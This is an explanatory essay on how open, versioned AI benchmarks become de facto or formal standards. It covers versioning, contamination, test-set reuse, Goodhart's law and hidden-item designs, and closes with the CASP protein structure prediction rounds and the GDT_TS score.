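# How open, versioned benchmarks become standards in AI evaluation, with biology as the reference

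## What a benchmark is and how one becomes a standard

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that many groups use to compare AI systems. Each question or task is called an item. One of the best-known benchmarks, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and high-school mathematics, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to follow progress. The European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks in several articles.

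Few benchmarks become standards. Often the creators test a handful of models and publish the scores in one paper, and nobody runs the benchmark again. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) used a language model to sort research papers and found 6,181 whose main contribution was a new benchmark, evaluation dataset or test environment. A separate search of five leading AI labs' reports on their own models found 166 benchmarks that at least two of the labs used. The counts come from different samples, so 166 out of 6,181 is not the share of benchmarks that become standards, but neither count suggests that the share is high.

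In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric, "picked up by a community of researchers as a shared framework" for comparing methods. Later studies often reuse this definition. The metric is the rule that turns outputs into a number. Two people can make a dataset and a metric in a few months, but by this definition a test that nobody else uses is not a benchmark yet, however good it is. Sim, in *Benchmarking*, a set of slides on how computer scientists came to share tests, similarly treats an evaluation from a single laboratory as only a possible starting point. Everyday usage is looser, and people call a test a benchmark on the day it comes out.

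### Why two scores may not compare

Suppose a laboratory builds Heron, an AI system that looks for mistakes in written lab protocols. The laboratory collects 200 protocols, plants one error in each, and reports that Heron finds 82% of the errors. Another group reports that its system, Otter, finds 74% of the errors in 150 protocols of its own. Even if both reports are honest, the eight-point gap doesn't show which system is better, because the tests were different. The errors in Otter's test may have been subtler. Heron may have had ten attempts at each protocol and Otter only one. Otter's makers may have given credit only for a correct repair, while Heron's gave credit for pointing at the right paragraph.

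Now a third group writes 300 new protocols and freezes them, together with the scoring code and instructions, as version 1.0. It runs both systems on this version, allowing one attempt and ten minutes per protocol. Heron finds 174 errors (58%) and Otter finds 210 (70%). With 300 items, luck alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. This supports the narrow conclusion that Otter finds more errors than Heron on version 1.0 under those limits.

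Face recognition was once in the same position as Heron and Otter. Before the US government's FERET programme began in 1993, only a few research groups tested on a common set of images. The programme's organisers, quoted by Raji and colleagues, wrote that there was "no method to make informed comparisons among various algorithms".

The third group used replicate-and-compare, which means running earlier systems on the same version of a benchmark and comparing their scores. A group with a new system of its own adds that system's score to the comparison. A plain rerun only repeats a published evaluation, on the same version, to check whether it gives the same score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) is a real example of replicate-and-compare. It ran three successive releases of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series with the same prompts, supporting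 software and computing budgets, so the differences between generations are due much less to differences in set-up.

Replicate-and-compare can still give a biased result if the people doing it favour one method. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2018), written for computational biologists, warns against tuning a new method extensively while leaving its competitors on their default settings. If Otter's makers had run the comparison and spent a month refining Otter's instructions but only an afternoon on Heron's, the scores of 70% and 58% would be much weaker evidence that Otter is better.

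In language model testing, elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Using identical prompts is not always fair, because a wording that suits one model may not suit another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by a group of government AI bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring every model the same way. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the aim is to compare prompts, but they may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. In the second case, testers should report what they tried.

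### What a version has to freeze

A version is a fixed, numbered state of a benchmark's items, scoring code and instructions. The name "MMLU" alone identifies a set of questions, but it doesn't specify how many worked examples the model sees first, whether it may reason before answering, or how the harness (the software that gives a model the items, collects its answers and scores them) decides which option the model chose. Two careful teams can therefore publish different MMLU scores for the same model.

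A single name can also cover a family of tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, to the testing firm Artificial Analysis's run of MATH-500, one member of the MATH family. Comparing that score with another model's score on the full MATH set would mean comparing results from two different tests.

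A benchmark has to fix more conditions when the model can act on a computer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, on long jobs at a desktop computer. Each release fixes the tasks, the testing code, the code of the websites the agent visits, and the images from which the virtual machines start. Scores are meant to be compared only within a single release. Corrections go into a new release, and the old one stays unchanged. A benchmark also needs to fix limits on time and computing. *WingBench* (2026), in which agents search for better wing designs, requires separate reporting for results under different budgets or different versions of the physics solver. The available tools need to be fixed too, because a model with a web browser may simply look up the answers.

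The working rule seems to be that any change that could affect a score requires a new version. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for protecting electrical grids, requires one for changes to labels, metrics or data splits, but not necessarily for an added baseline, which may leave existing results unchanged. *f2x50* (2026), a test of translating old Fortran programs into other languages, forbids silent changes after release and lists each correction in a public changelog.

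A version helps readers only if a paper can cite it. A citable release is a version with a permanent identifier, usually a DOI like those journals give to articles. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that an archive may issue both a "version DOI", which leads to one frozen state, and a "concept DOI", which stands for the whole series. If an author cites the concept DOI, readers can tell which benchmark was used but not which version.

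Most published benchmark scores come without all the basic settings needed to run the evaluation again. Reuel and colleagues gathered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric from public sources, and 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, was missing from 93.9%.

A frozen version of a test can be perfectly repeatable and still have very little construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Freezing also gives contamination and saturation time to develop. Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, and it becomes more likely the longer the items are on the open internet. Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. MMLU is near or past that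 point. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes scores above 90 for several leading models, and no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

Benchmark makers can guard against contamination by keeping a held-out set of items or answers that the people being tested never see. Blind assessment is stricter because everyone submits predictions before the answers are public, so nobody can tune a system to them. With either method, outsiders cannot freely rerun the test while part of it is secret.

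### From one paper to a standard

A benchmark goes from a one-off paper to a standard in five steps: it is released publicly, outsiders rerun it, rivals report results on it, it is maintained under numbered versions, and it is adopted in written rules. Benchmarks do not always take these steps in order (*f2x50* had a version number and a changelog from its first release), but each step can fail in a different way.

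Public release means outsiders can obtain the items, the scoring code and the instructions. Some authors never publish the code, and others withhold items to prevent contamination or because the items are dangerous. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks for the safety of language models and found public code for 27.

Then someone outside the original team has to get the benchmark running. Two researchers working for Chu and colleagues tried this independently, allowing up to four hours of setup and debugging per benchmark, and only 39% of the repositories worked without modification. Benchmarks with ready-to-run code also gathered citations faster, as did those with prominent authors, but tidy code was not linked to faster citation. These are correlations across a small group of papers, but broken software very likely puts people off.

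When a closed model gets a different score on a rerun test, the person running it may not know whether the model has changed, and benchmark makers cannot fix this. Developers offer dated model names as stable versions, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that the identifier meant to reveal changes behind such a name is not itself a stable reference.

Outside checks of individual scores are rare. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues assembled, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. This figure doesn't measure the share of benchmarks that fail at this step, because two labs can run the same benchmark on different models.

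A benchmark begins to look like a standard when developers that did not make it publish their scores on it, largely because their competitors do. These scores appear in the model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) treats a benchmark as influential once two separate release reports cite it.

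Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line, easily qualifies as a standard because models from five competing developers have scores on the same numbered version. For version 2.1, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 89.1% for Claude Opus 5, 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.3% for Kimi K3 and 88.2% for GLM-5.3. These scores are within 2.4 points of each other, which suggests that version 2.1 can do little more to separate the models. Developers do not have to take part, though, and one that does badly can leave the score out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* points out that a missing score may reflect saturation, cost or strategy, and that readers often cannot tell which.

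A popular benchmark needs upkeep because users find wrong answers, and websites and software libraries change. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) calls a benchmark "a maintenance commitment", which is hard to fund after the paper is published. *WingBench* states that it guarantees no period of maintenance.

Some benchmarks are vulnerable because they depend on a service that someone else runs. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of whether models produce hateful text, relies for its scoring on the Perspective API, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes as soon to close. Without it, nobody can produce new scores that are comparable with the old ones. Even good maintenance can make scores harder to compare. Recent model reports use Terminal-Bench versions from 2.0 to 4.0, and scores from different versions can't be compared until someone reruns the systems on the same version.

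Written rules come last. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*), but the Act names no particular benchmark. This is understandable, because naming a version would tie regulators to a test that may saturate within a year, while naming only the benchmark would leave open which test the law meant.

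### Kinds of standard

MMLU and Terminal-Bench are de facto standards, meaning that people report results on them because others do, not because a rule requires it. A formal standard is a test or procedure that a standards body, regulator or consortium has adopted with written rules. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, stress that formal standards rest on technical expertise and an agreed procedure for reaching consensus, and that most are voluntary. Since most formal standards are voluntary too, the main difference is that a formal standard has an owner and a procedure for changing it. When a de facto standard turns out to be flawed, there may be nobody responsible for withdrawing it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) observes that AI labs have little incentive to drop tests on which their models look good.

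Standards also differ in what they cover. A content standard specifies which test to run, for instance "run both systems on version 1.0 of the protocol test". A reporting standard leaves the choice of test open but requires evaluators to disclose the version, the prompts, the number of attempts and the computing budget. A comparison that others can check needs both, because results from different tests aren't comparable even when they are well reported, and nobody can check results from a shared test if the reporting is poor.

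In AI, official bodies seem to have worked mostly on procedure and reporting, while custom still largely determines which tests everyone runs. NIST, the US standards agency, opened its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for comment in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and covers how to choose, run and report benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise tells evaluators to survey the public benchmarks and pick ones that suit their purpose.

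### Two senses of "biology"

Biology enters this subject in two ways. One is through biologists' assessment of their own methods. Biologists rely on software to predict such things as how genes behave, and they have long tested which programs work. In the DREAM challenges, for example, which are open competitions, entrants predict results that the organisers keep hidden. *Gene Expression Prediction by Soft Integration and the Elastic Net*, from the best-performing team in one challenge, explains that a laboratory testing its own method has probably tuned it to the expected outcome, which entrants cannot do while the answers are hidden. The paper adds that this protection lasts only until the answers are released. Completed challenges remain useful as shared tests, and by March 2016 *DREAMTools*, a common scoring package, let researchers run new methods on more than 80% of them. This work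 is informative because biologists have used blind assessment and fixed reference data for years and can check predictions against laboratory measurements.

The other sense concerns what AI models know and can do in biology. A ChemBio evaluation tests whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Developers now include such results in their model reports. For example, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, among the benchmarks in xAI's release of Grok 4.1. The five-step route is unusually hard to follow for these tests. Even public release is disputed, because publishing the questions may spread dangerous information. It is also unclear how to interpret the scores, since a model that answers questions about pathogens correctly may not be of real help to someone in a laboratory.

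## Theories of why shared tests work and why they fail

### The common task method

In the common task method, many research groups work on one task with the same data, and a neutral organisation scores and ranks their systems using a fixed metric. US government programmes developed the method for speech and text in the 1980s, and today's AI benchmarks largely descend from it.

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the sharing of test data to Bell Labs around 1960, where Highleyman and Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Until then, each laboratory had tested its character-reading method on its own samples. Bledsoe and Browning, for instance, had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it scored 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran it on the punch cards. The handwriting on the cards may simply have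 been harder to read, but nobody could have known that from Bledsoe and Browning's paper. Highleyman then offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and postage, and warned that it was an incomplete and temporary standard.

Shared testing became an established method when funding came to depend on it. In the 1980s, US funders distrusted AI research after a decade of disappointing results. Charles Wayne, a manager at the defence research agency DARPA, restarted funding for speech and language work by tying it to evaluation. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time. NIST prepared the test data and did the scoring. Researchers complained, and one compared it to being back in first grade. Text programmes followed, including TIPSTER, whose planning began in 1989 (Prange,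 *Evaluation Driven Research*), and the Text Retrieval Conference, which started in 1992. NIST continued to run evaluations for decades. Its *Past Projects* describes yearly translation tests for a programme called GALE, which scored systems by how many edits their output needed to become fluent and accurate.

ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs from 2009, and GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, brought the method into academic research without a government agency to judge the results. ImageNet supported progress in image recognition for nearly a decade, while systems saturated GLUE in about a year.

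Shared tests are usually said to succeed because they make systems easier to compare. A group that wants to compare its system with ten others can run its own and look up the other scores, instead of obtaining and running all ten. A shared test also removes some of the variation between experiments, so a study of a given size can detect smaller differences. Microsoft Research's *On Evaluating Language Technologies* explains this for document search. Because scoring took little effort, groups in the DARPA programmes ended up testing their systems every hour and keeping whatever changes helped.

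It is hard to prove that benchmarks caused the progress, because computing power and datasets were also growing and we cannot observe how the field would have developed without them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay broadly sympathetic to benchmarks, calls their success "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". Perhaps the better evidence is that some laboratories joined the DARPA evaluations without DARPA money, which suggests that they thought the comparison was worth funding themselves.

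Even if the explanation is right, it is only a reason to expect progress on the metric. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. A team won in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. The company had also moved into streaming, where it could observe what customers did and cared less about predicting their star ratings.

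### Coordination and upkeep

An open benchmark is what economics calls a public good, because one group's use leaves just as much for the next and it is hard to keep anyone out. It also becomes more useful as more people report scores on it. Ten scores on the same version allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and an eleventh adds ten more. A developer choosing between an excellent new test with no scores and a mediocre old one with fifty therefore has a good reason to pick the old one. This makes a benchmark a coordination device, whose value comes mostly from others using it too. The first choice of benchmark can be almost accidental. Orr and Kang describe how a team picks a dataset because it is convenient, the team's paper becomes well known, and later teams have to use the same dataset to show that they have done better.

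Someone who spends a week correcting a benchmark's wrong answers does all the work for a benefit that every user shares. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that even LiveBench, a language-model test that gets fresh questions regularly, depends on the goodwill of one team. Careful construction is also poorly rewarded. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a well-promoted test that will soon saturate brings its makers as much short-term credit as a rigorous one, and is much easier to make. This theory predicts many new benchmarks but too few maintained ones, which fits the 6,181 benchmark papers and the broken repositories described earlier. DARPA avoided this shortage by paying for the work, and a company that sells evaluations has its own reason to maintain its tests.

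Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, simulated how a few tests come to dominate. One evaluator arrives at each step. With probability γ she publishes a new benchmark, and otherwise she picks an existing benchmark *i* with a probability proportional to

$$A_i^{\alpha}\, e^{-\beta O_i}$$

Here *A* is the benchmark's accumulated authority, which goes up by one with each use. *O* is its "over-fit debt", which also goes up by one with each use but slowly declines while evaluators use other tests. The penalty β determines how much that debt deters evaluators. The exponent α was 1.5, which makes popularity compound. If two benchmarks have authority 100 and 50 and equal debt, the evaluator is 2.8 times as likely to choose the first, although it has only twice the authority.

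Each run lasted 10,000 steps. Cebrian and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the benchmarks' shares of authority, which gives 1 if a single test has all the authority and 0.2 if five tests share it equally. With almost no new benchmarks, one test came to dominate however heavy the penalty for overuse. Once the rate of new benchmarks (γ) passed roughly 0.0001, concentration fell below 0.2. Raising the penalty made little difference. Cebrian and colleagues also write in the abstract that a rapid inflow of tests can temporarily disrupt coordination, but they report results only for concentration.

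These results are less informative than they look, because the simulations add few new benchmarks. At γ = 0.0001, a run of 10,000 steps adds one on average, and the highest rate tried adds about 20. Researchers publish thousands of benchmarks, so if the model were right, influence should probably be well spread out. The paper's measurements of the real field don't settle whether it is, because they are inconsistent. They give the leading institution 31% of all benchmark authority, which alone would put the concentration index at 0.096 or more, but the reported index for institutions is 0.042.

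The simulation also gives evaluators no benefit from using the same test as others, so Cebrian and colleagues argue for a trade-off between comparability and path dependence without support from the model. The argument is still a good one. If 20 systems all report results on one test, 190 direct comparisons are possible, but only 40 remain if the systems are spread evenly over four tests. However, when one test dominates, early decisions about tasks and scoring shape what everyone works on for years, and abilities that the test leaves out get less attention. An early case of this path dependence is Highleyman's punch cards, which laboratories adopted because they were available, despite his warning.

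### How a test set wears out

A score on a test is an estimate of how a system would do on all questions of that kind. With 10,000 yes/no items, luck typically moves one system's score by about half a percentage point. If *k* systems take a test of *n* items, and their makers fixed all of them before seeing any score, the largest error among them grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

The logarithm appears because the chance that one score is off by more than a margin ε shrinks exponentially with *n*ε². The chance that at least one of *k* scores is off by that much is at most *k* times larger, and a slightly wider margin offsets that factor. For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the formula gives about 0.03, or three percentage points, ignoring constants.

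Developers don't work like that, of course. They look at the last score and change the next system. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) calls benchmarks "stateful" for this reason: each attempt draws on what earlier attempts revealed. In the worst case the error then grows as

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

which for the same numbers is about 0.32, again ignoring constants.

A simple attack shows how this can happen. An attacker submits 1,000 files of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes/no questions whose answers are hidden. Each file scores close to 50%, and the best reaches about 51.6%. The attacker then reverses every answer in the files that scored below 50%, so that all the files are slightly better than chance on this test, and takes the majority answer to each question. These majority answers score about 60% on the test, but the same procedure would score only 50% on new questions. The inflation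 is therefore about ten points, which is less than the 32 that the formula suggests without its constant, but still large for a method that uses no knowledge of the subject. Because the attack needs only the reported scores, keeping the answers hidden is not enough to protect a test.

Textbooks call this adaptive overfitting. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of challenges and turning each one into a development set after its round.

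In practice, reusing a test set has usually done little damage. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a competition platform owned by Google, where entrants see one ranking throughout and a separate test set decides the final one. They found little sign of severe overfitting to the visible ranking. Models scored lower on new test images for ImageNet, but their order stayed largely the same. Several explanations may each be partly right. One is that real entrants do not submit random guesses. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, argue that models tend to make the same mistakes, so 1,000 similar models offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 1,000 unrelated ones. Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst-case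 overfitting is smaller when each question has many possible answers. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, their bound for the example above falls from 0.32 to about 0.10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Test organisers can also limit what the scores reveal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a "reusable holdout", in which an algorithm sits between the developers and the hidden data and controls the answers they get. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), the number of safe uses then grows roughly as the square of the number of items, so doubling the test set allows about four times as many. Another method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the record, so most of the coin-flip files would get no useful feedback. Researchers who ignore everything except clear records act as if a Ladder were in place,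 which is another explanation for the reassuring results.

That explanation is weaker for language models, because their leaderboards rarely have just one record to beat. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, considered leaderboards that score each model on several criteria and let users choose the weights. Many more submissions can then be the best at something, and each new best reveals information about the test set. With a few fixed criteria, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows with log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. When the number of criteria is around log *k*, it grows with √*k*. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the number of items needed in the first case and multiplies it by about 32 in the second.

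Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four real language-model leaderboards, with up to 32,768 submissions that switched at random between two existing models. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard instead revealed the task-by-task scores of each submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. On HELM Lite, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. No ordinary developer submits 32,768 random mixtures, and they leave open how often normal work runs into the problem. But for a public test, nobody outside a company knows how many private runs came before the published score, so outsiders can't put the right *k* into the formula.

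### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This happens because a score depends on other things as well as the ability it is meant to measure. Once the score brings rewards, people work on whichever of these raises it with the least effort.

Suppose the makers of Otter, the imaginary protocol checker from the previous section, have ten weeks to work on it. A week of real improvement adds one point to Otter's performance on actual lab protocols and one point to its score on version 1.0. A week spent learning the patterns in version 1.0's planted errors adds three points to the score and nothing to real performance. If nobody cares about the test, the makers spend all ten weeks on real improvement, and both numbers rise by ten. If sales depend on the test, they spend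 all ten weeks learning the patterns, and the score rises by 30 while real performance stays the same. A check made before sales depended on the test would have found the benchmark valid, because the score and real performance were rising together.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, describe this as a principal-agent problem. The benchmark's maker (the principal) sets the rewards but can't fully observe where the developer (the agent) chooses to put its effort. A developer can also raise its published score without changing any model, by selecting which results to publish. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, and published only the strongest. If 27 versions were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent,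 the highest score would still be about two standard errors too high on average.

Goodhart's law implies that a benchmark becomes a worse measure as people optimize for it, but gives little indication of how quickly. Researchers competed intensely on ImageNet for years, and its rankings mostly remained reliable. One likely reason is that everyone trained on the same images, so any over-adaptation inflated competitors' scores by similar amounts. The Max Planck Institute essay concludes that benchmark rankings carry over reliably to new data, but scores don't. This protection is weaker for language models because each developer trains on its own, mostly undisclosed, collection of text. A model that has seen far more test-like material may therefore outrank a better one. The essay's remedy is to train every model further on the same task data before the test. That could work well for open models,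 but developers of closed ones may not give the access it requires.

### Open or hidden items

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, want to replace fixed public benchmarks with a steady series of competitions, each with new tasks that all entrants face at the same time. They propose treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet, which means a published test can't be trustworthy for long. If the field has to choose, they would favor tests that resist leaks over tests that others can repeat.

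The best of these competitions score entrants against answers that don't exist when they submit. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them, as entrants do for protein structures in CASP. The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months, then tests them on software problems that people reported during that time. Contamination is nearly impossible in this design, which is an advantage over any list of questions on the internet.

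Competitions are hard to use as a general replacement for benchmarks because models are released at different times. Under the proposed rule, a model released a month after a round can't take that round's test. Winners of different rounds faced different tasks, so their scores are little use for measuring progress unless someone enters the older systems again. Kaggle's most secure contests also run the submitted models on its own isolated computers, and companies with valuable closed models are unlikely to hand them over. Competitions can also leak clues to the answers. In one on radio signals from space, the organisers added artificial signals using a different numerical precision from the real recordings, which was enough to tell them apart. Sculley and colleagues, who did the work at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, report this themselves. They reply that thousands of entrants find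 such flaws quickly, which seems right for big contests and less so for small ones.

Truong and colleagues recommend hiding only a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) and publishing its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does so). Their model is the SAT, the US college admissions test, whose owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's face recognition tests also come fairly close to this.

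Part of the case for secrecy comes from economic theory. A developer that knows the benchmark's maker will pick one of two sets of scoring weights at random has to spread its effort over everything that might count. In one model this beats any transparent scheme, provided that the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the maker about its own strengths. But in other models, hiding the rule can make an assessment less accurate when the assessor misjudges what people believe about the rule, and groups that pool their information can partly work it out while outsiders can't. Most of these models concern people facing a classifier or an employer, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy. Their conclusions also depend on whether developers respond to a visible test by gaming it or by improving. If developers mostly improve, secrecy deprives them of useful guidance.

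Shared tests also depend on trust in whoever holds the questions. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to developers, so its customers' data may resemble its tests even if nobody intends it, and outsiders can't check. NIST has no competing product, which probably explains much of its credibility.

The case for open items is that anyone can look for wrong answers, rerun a surprising score, or argue that the questions don't measure what they are supposed to measure. Stanford publishes HELM's prompts, outputs and scoring code for this purpose. Supporters of full openness would handle contamination by continually adding new material, but that material is exposed as soon as it appears, and inspecting the questions can't reveal whether a closed model trained on them.

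People can find some faults in a test without seeing its questions, which helps Truong and colleagues' position. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This handicaps those five against any later model of equal ability. The problem can be identified from the published selection procedure alone. But someone has to see a question to find out that its answer key is wrong.

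Wohnig and colleagues therefore propose PeerBench, a system that keeps test questions secret for a limited time. Before a test, organisers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers. Nobody can read the material from the fingerprint, but the two would no longer match if anyone altered the material. After each round the organisers replace a fixed share of the questions and can release the old ones for inspection. This answers most of the objections on both sides, but it takes a lot of work. If a test of 1,000 questions replaced a quarter of them every month, someone would have to write, check and pay for 3,000 new ones a year. Scores from different rounds would also be harder to compare, because the questions would have changed. Wohnig and colleagues would adjust the scores statistically. Rerunning the older systems on the new questions would be more direct, as long as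 their developers still offered them.

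## Blind prediction rounds in protein structure research

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Determining the shape by experiment can take years. Since 1994, CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well computer programs can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Every two years the organisers collect structures that laboratories haven't published yet, release only the sequences, and compare the predictions with the experimental structures. CASP uses the common task method, with the answers kept unpublished until the predictions are in.

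### How a round works

The latest round, CASP17, took place in 2026. The organisers first asked laboratories for targets, which are proteins, RNA molecules or complexes of several molecules whose structures the laboratories expected to make public before September. In the call for targets, they told laboratories to keep the data out of papers, preprints, conference materials and the Protein Data Bank (the public archive of experimental structures) until the modelling phase ended, because even a conference poster could reveal a structure to the people trying to predict it.

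According to the CASP (2026) timetable, the first sequences came out at the end of April, the last were due by 31 July, and modelling closed on 31 August. Anyone could enter. Some entrants are servers, programs that return predictions automatically and usually have about three days to do so. Others are expert groups, whose members can improve a prediction by hand. A group can normally submit five models of each target and marks one as its first choice.

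In the 2024 round of CASP, entrants predicted many protein complexes twice, first without knowing how many copies of each chain the complex contained, and then with the numbers given by the organisers. CASP had always supplied this information before. Withholding it made the test harder but more realistic, because a biologist with a new protein often doesn't have it. Many groups still worked out the right numbers for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes.

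Independent assessors then score the models. Assessors may not compete in the category they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. Assessors can add new measures, but where possible they also apply the previous round's criteria. If the average score rises by ten points under a new measure but by two under the old one, most of the apparent progress comes from the change of measure, and nobody could tell this from the new scores alone.

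Two other rules deal with problems common in AI testing. CASP's usual ranking method penalises groups for targets they skip, so a group can't improve its position by entering only the easy ones. Entrants must describe their methods in an abstract, which CASP publishes. Groups that don't submit one aren't recognised by the assessors and can't give a talk at the conference.

Assessors also use the abstracts. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted the 2024 entrants by the methods they described and found that groups using some version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction program, did better than groups using none. But only 69 of the 161 groups that submitted predictions in the single-protein category supplied an abstract. Some laboratories enter several groups, so this doesn't mean that more than half of the laboratories didn't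 describe their methods.

### The GDT_TS score

CASP's best-known measure is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. To calculate it, software lays the predicted protein chain over the experimental one and finds how many residues (the amino acids in the chain) it can bring close to their true positions. It does this for four distances: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. The score is the mean of the four percentages:

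$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

If a model of a 200-residue protein places 120 residues within 1 ångström, 160 within 2, 184 within 4 and 196 within 8, the percentages are 60, 80, 92 and 98, and the score is their average, 82.5. The remaining four residues are more than 8 ångströms out, but the score would be the same if they were 80 ångströms out. This is deliberate, since averaging the squared errors could give a good model a terrible score because of one loose end of the chain.

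Chen, in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, describes scores in the 20s and 30s as nothing like the real structure and 100 as an exact match, although a model gets 100 if every residue is within 1 ångström. Assessors therefore also use a stricter version, GDT_HA, with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If the model above had 30% of its residues within 0.5 ångströms, its GDT_HA would be 65.5. Two papers could therefore report a "GDT" of 82.5 and a "GDT" of 65.5 for the same model.

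Yuan and colleagues explain that GDT_TS also tends to be lower for large proteins, because a small error in the angle between two parts of a long chain moves distant residues a long way. CASP reduces this problem by dividing some proteins into separately scored pieces called evaluation units.

### What the rounds found

For most of CASP's history, progress was slow. Chen puts typical scores before 2020 between the 30s and 50s, though proteins with a close relative of known structure did better. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Chen that without such clear results, researchers would have spent years on ideas that didn't work. Moult is judging his own project, and nobody can observe how the field would have developed without CASP. But his claim is plausible, because a group whose method fails on proteins it has never seen can't blame a rival's choice of examples.

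In 2018, predictors got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold2, a neural network trained on the Protein Data Bank. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports a median GDT_TS above 90 that year, counting the best model from any group for each evaluation unit. Many of the models were about as accurate as experimental structures.

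The next big jump in accuracy came in 2022, for complexes of several proteins, after entrants had learned to apply AlphaFold's methods to them. CASP assesses complexes together with CAPRI (the Critical Assessment of PRedicted Interactions), a separate contest about how proteins bind, so two teams judge the same predictions by different measures. That year's joint round had 37 targets, and *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* reports an evaluation of 21,941 models.

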